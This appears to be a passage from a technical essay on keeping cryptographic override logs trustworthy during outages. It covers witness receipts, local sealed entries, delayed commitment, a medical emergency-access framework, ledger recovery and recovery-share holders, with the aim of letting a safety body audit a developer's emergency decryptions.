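In Certificate Transparency, a signed timestamp is a promise to add a certificate to the log, and browsers needn't wait for anyone to check that the certificate was added. Laurie and colleagues explain that the check happens separately so that network problems and firewalls don't delay the connection. Anyone who has seen the timestamp can later request an inclusion proof, and failure to supply one is a violation of the log's rules.

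This works well for websites because they can obtain their timestamps before anyone visits. An override request doesn't exist until the emergency, so someone has to sign the promise during the outage. The log keeper can do that if its signing service still works and only the software that updates the log has failed. If the whole log is down, the engineers need a second one. Certificate policies often require at least two timestamps for each certificate, according to IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft internet standard. For overrides, the device could accept a promise from either of two logs run by different organisations.

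Suppose the log keeper has 24 hours to add the request. A log keeper helping the developer could sign the promise at 1:15 am and never add the entry. From 1:15 the next morning, anyone with the promise could prove that the log keeper had broken it, but the engineers would have no reason to show the promise to anyone.

The device should therefore keep its own copy and include that copy whenever it signs a root hash for the safety body. The root hash alone wouldn't reveal the override, because the device can't update the hash until the request is in the log.

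### Accepting receipts from witnesses

Witnesses normally sign root hashes that come from the log, and a log that is down produces no new ones. To help during an outage, witnesses would have to store the engineers' request themselves, sign a receipt for it, and send the request to the log when the log came back online.

With five witnesses, the device could require receipts from any three. The next morning the safety body would ask the witnesses what they had stored. As with the five trustees, answers from any three would be enough.

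The safety body could run one of the witnesses as an automatic server, so that it works while staff are asleep. CORDE's designers considered a similar design, in which each declaration would go straight to the user and the service would wait for an acknowledgement. They decided against it because agents have to keep working while their users are offline, and running a server all the time is a burden. A safety body that expects only a few overrides a year could reasonably accept that burden. But if the device always required a receipt from that server, the safety body could block an override by switching the server off.

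Witnesses are also better than an exception that requires proof of an outage. To be sure the log was down, the device would need a signed statement from someone the developer didn't control. Anyone who could supply that statement during the outage could store the request instead.

The witnesses are no help if the engineers can't contact them. But the device doesn't need a connection, so an engineer could send the request from a phone outside the building and bring the receipts back.

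### Acting on a local entry

If the engineers can't reach anyone, the device could save a sealed entry, decrypt the file, and rely on the developer to publish the entry later.

Ryan's device already allows something similar, although he doesn't present it as a way to handle outages. The device checks that the new log extends the old one, but it doesn't check who extended it. In the seven-entry example, engineers who had saved the hashes L6, N4–5 and N0–3 could add their request as entry 7 on a laptop. They could then calculate the new root hash and both proofs, and the device would accept them.

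When the public log returned, the log keeper would have to add exactly the same entry 7. If it added anything else first, the safety body's next check of the device's root hash would reveal the split. To make Ryan's device refuse during an outage, the parties would have to set it to also require a signature from the log keeper or the witnesses.

This option leaves the developer in control of the only record. If the developer destroyed the device and blamed a power surge, the safety body would get no answer to its next check. It should then assume that someone had used the override, but it couldn't find out which files they had opened. The developer could hide the loss until that check, which would be less than a day away if checks were daily but could be weeks away if they were monthly.

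The developer could also restore the device to its state before the override. Endorsers on other machines would normally prevent this, but the device couldn't reach them either, so it would need a hardware counter of its own.

The parties could limit the damage by blocking a second local override until the first one's entry appears in the public log, and by never letting a local override open the test questions.

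### Delaying publication or commitment

The engineers may have a good reason to keep a request secret for a while even when the log is working. If the unknown address belongs to a thief who reads the public log, an entry about the investigation would alert the thief.

They can commit to the request now and publish it later. At 1:15 am they log a hash of the full request combined with a random number. The random number prevents the thief from guessing the request and checking the guess against the hash. They give the request and the number to the device, which confirms that they match the logged hash before it decrypts anything. A week later they publish both, and anyone can verify that they wrote the request before the decryption and haven't changed it since.

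The engineers might refuse to publish an embarrassing request, but its hash would remain in the log, and the parties could set a deadline for explaining it. A safer method is to include a copy of the request encrypted for the safety body, which could read it the next morning without the engineers' help. The device would need to check that this copy was genuine.

Delaying commitment is more serious. If the engineers open the file during the outage but don't write the log entry until 3 am, the log proves only that the entry existed by 3 am, whatever time they put in it. By then they have read the file, so they can choose a reason that fits what they found or leave out a second file they opened.

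A signed promise or a local sealed entry can fix the wording of the request in advance, but the entry could still fail to reach the log. Witness receipts come closest to the original rule, because several outside parties have the request before the device decrypts the file.

### A medical override that requires evidence

*An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework*, the design for health records mentioned at the start, requires evidence of an emergency before it allows an override:

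1. A clinician logs in and identifies the patient with a biometric scan. Medical devices measure signs such as heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen.
2. The software works out what kind of emergency the measurements indicate, such as a stroke, and which categories of record are relevant.
3. An outside authority checks the clinician's and patient's identities and a hash of the measurements. It then signs a token that names both people, the permitted categories and an expiry time.
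4. The record system uses the token to retrieve only records in those categories. It logs the possession and use of the token so that someone can review the access later.

The signed token must exist before the system releases any records, but the published steps don't require the system to commit the log entry first. A crash after the release but before the commit could leave a disclosure with no entry. The design also relies on trusted central systems to follow the rules instead of enforcing them cryptographically. If the outside authority kept a copy of every token, an auditor could compare those copies with the log and find missing entries.

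The system needs a token from the authority to retrieve emergency records, so an unreachable authority would block a doctor just as an unreachable log would block the engineers. The framework describes no alternative for that case.

The design's strength is that an outage alone doesn't trigger the override, since cutting a network cable doesn't change a patient's blood oxygen. The system also limits how much it discloses. In simulations with invented records of 500 items, it released from 7% of a record for low blood sugar to 22% for trauma.

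The parties could apply both ideas to the sealed system by having the device require a signed report from an independently run network gateway showing traffic to an unapproved address, and then open only that night's activity. The developer might still be able to make the system send suspicious traffic on purpose, but the gateway would record it.

### Recovering a log that stays down

The *Confidential Consortium Framework*, or CCF, can restart a failed ledger from a single surviving copy of its files. Microsoft's *Disaster Recovery* recommends doing this only when the operators are confident that the ledger won't recover by itself, partly because every user then needs a new certificate. A two-hour outage might well end before anyone should begin. The procedure has three stages:

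1. The operators start a new service from the old files and restore the public entries.
2. The ledger's members vote on whether to accept the new service. Their proposal names the old and new services' identities, and the ledger records both.
3. Members who hold recovery shares submit them. When enough shares have arrived, the TEE reconstructs the key to the private entries. Nobody can add new entries while the machines are restoring the private ones.

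The recovered ledger may be missing committed entries. In Microsoft's example, one machine's copy runs to entry 243 and another's only to entry 203, so the operators choose the longer copy. If the override were entry 230, a developer that operated the ledger could hide the longer copy and claim that only the shorter one had survived. The developer couldn't hide the recovery, because the service's identity would change and a counter records the number of recoveries. Before voting, the safety body should check that the restored ledger contains every entry covered by the latest root hash the body has saved.

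Ryan's device would also expose the loss, because if it had already accepted entry 230, it would reject a log rebuilt from entry 203. But the engineers would then have no emergency access until someone found the missing entries, so the parties should keep several copies of the log in different places.

### Who could hold the recovery shares

Recovery shares can be used to bypass the log. CCF encrypts its private entries with a ledger key and divides the means of recovering that key among the share holders. Microsoft explains that the latest shares unlock the ledger's whole history, because each new ledger key encrypts the one before it. Enough holders with a copy of the ledger's files could therefore combine their shares and decrypt the private entries on an ordinary computer, without a vote or a new log entry.

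Using CCF's recovery shares to decrypt the ledger's private entries would be a silent override if those entries included the keys to the sealed material. CORDE's ledger, for example, manages the key to users' saved conversations. CORDE doesn't assume that anyone uses the recovery shares, so it avoids depending on their holders.

The parties can remove most of the danger by storing only requests in the ledger and keeping the decryption keys in the override device or with the trustees. If the requests were public or stored as hashes, the operators could restore them without recovery shares.

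If the ledger has to store valuable secrets, neither the developer nor the safety body should be able to gather enough shares with the help of people it controls. According to Microsoft's *Accepting Recovery and Submitting Shares*, the members who submit shares don't have to be those who voted for the recovery. The developer and the safety body could therefore both have votes, with both required, while people chosen by the university, the charity and other independent organisations held the shares. The vote matters because members can also change the number of shares required. There should be a few spare holders, since the ledger can't recover if too many lose their keys.

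There is a precedent for outside key holders at IANA, the body that coordinates the internet's names and numbers. *Trusted Community Representative Roles* describes the outside representatives who help IANA protect important keys, some of whom hold shares of a recovery key. Representatives who may have to attend an emergency key ceremony must keep their travel documents valid, and IANA expects to hold such a ceremony 48 to 72 hours after announcing it. That would be far too late for the engineers at 1:15 am, but could be soon enough to restore the log if witnesses were recording overrides in the meantime.

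### Drills and separate power

The parties should test these arrangements before they need them. A few times a year, they could take the public log offline without warning and ask an engineer to open a dummy file using the witnesses. Once the log was back online, they would check that the request had reached it, that the safety body could read the request, and that the device accepted the updated log. The developer couldn't later describe a real override as a drill, because the entry would contain the hash of the file. In a separate exercise, the parties could use the recovery shares on a test copy of the ledger to check whether any holder had lost a key.

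The log also needs its own power supply, network connection and administrators, so that a failure at the developer's data centre doesn't affect it. Extra machines protect against the failure of individual machines but don't provide this independence. In a CCF test with three machines, new entries stopped when the lead machine failed and resumed after another took over, while users could read existing entries throughout. A five-machine ledger can continue after losing any two machines, but it will stop if all five are in a building that loses power. The engineers need a way to reach the log after disconnecting the data centre, such as a battery-powered laptop with a mobile connection.
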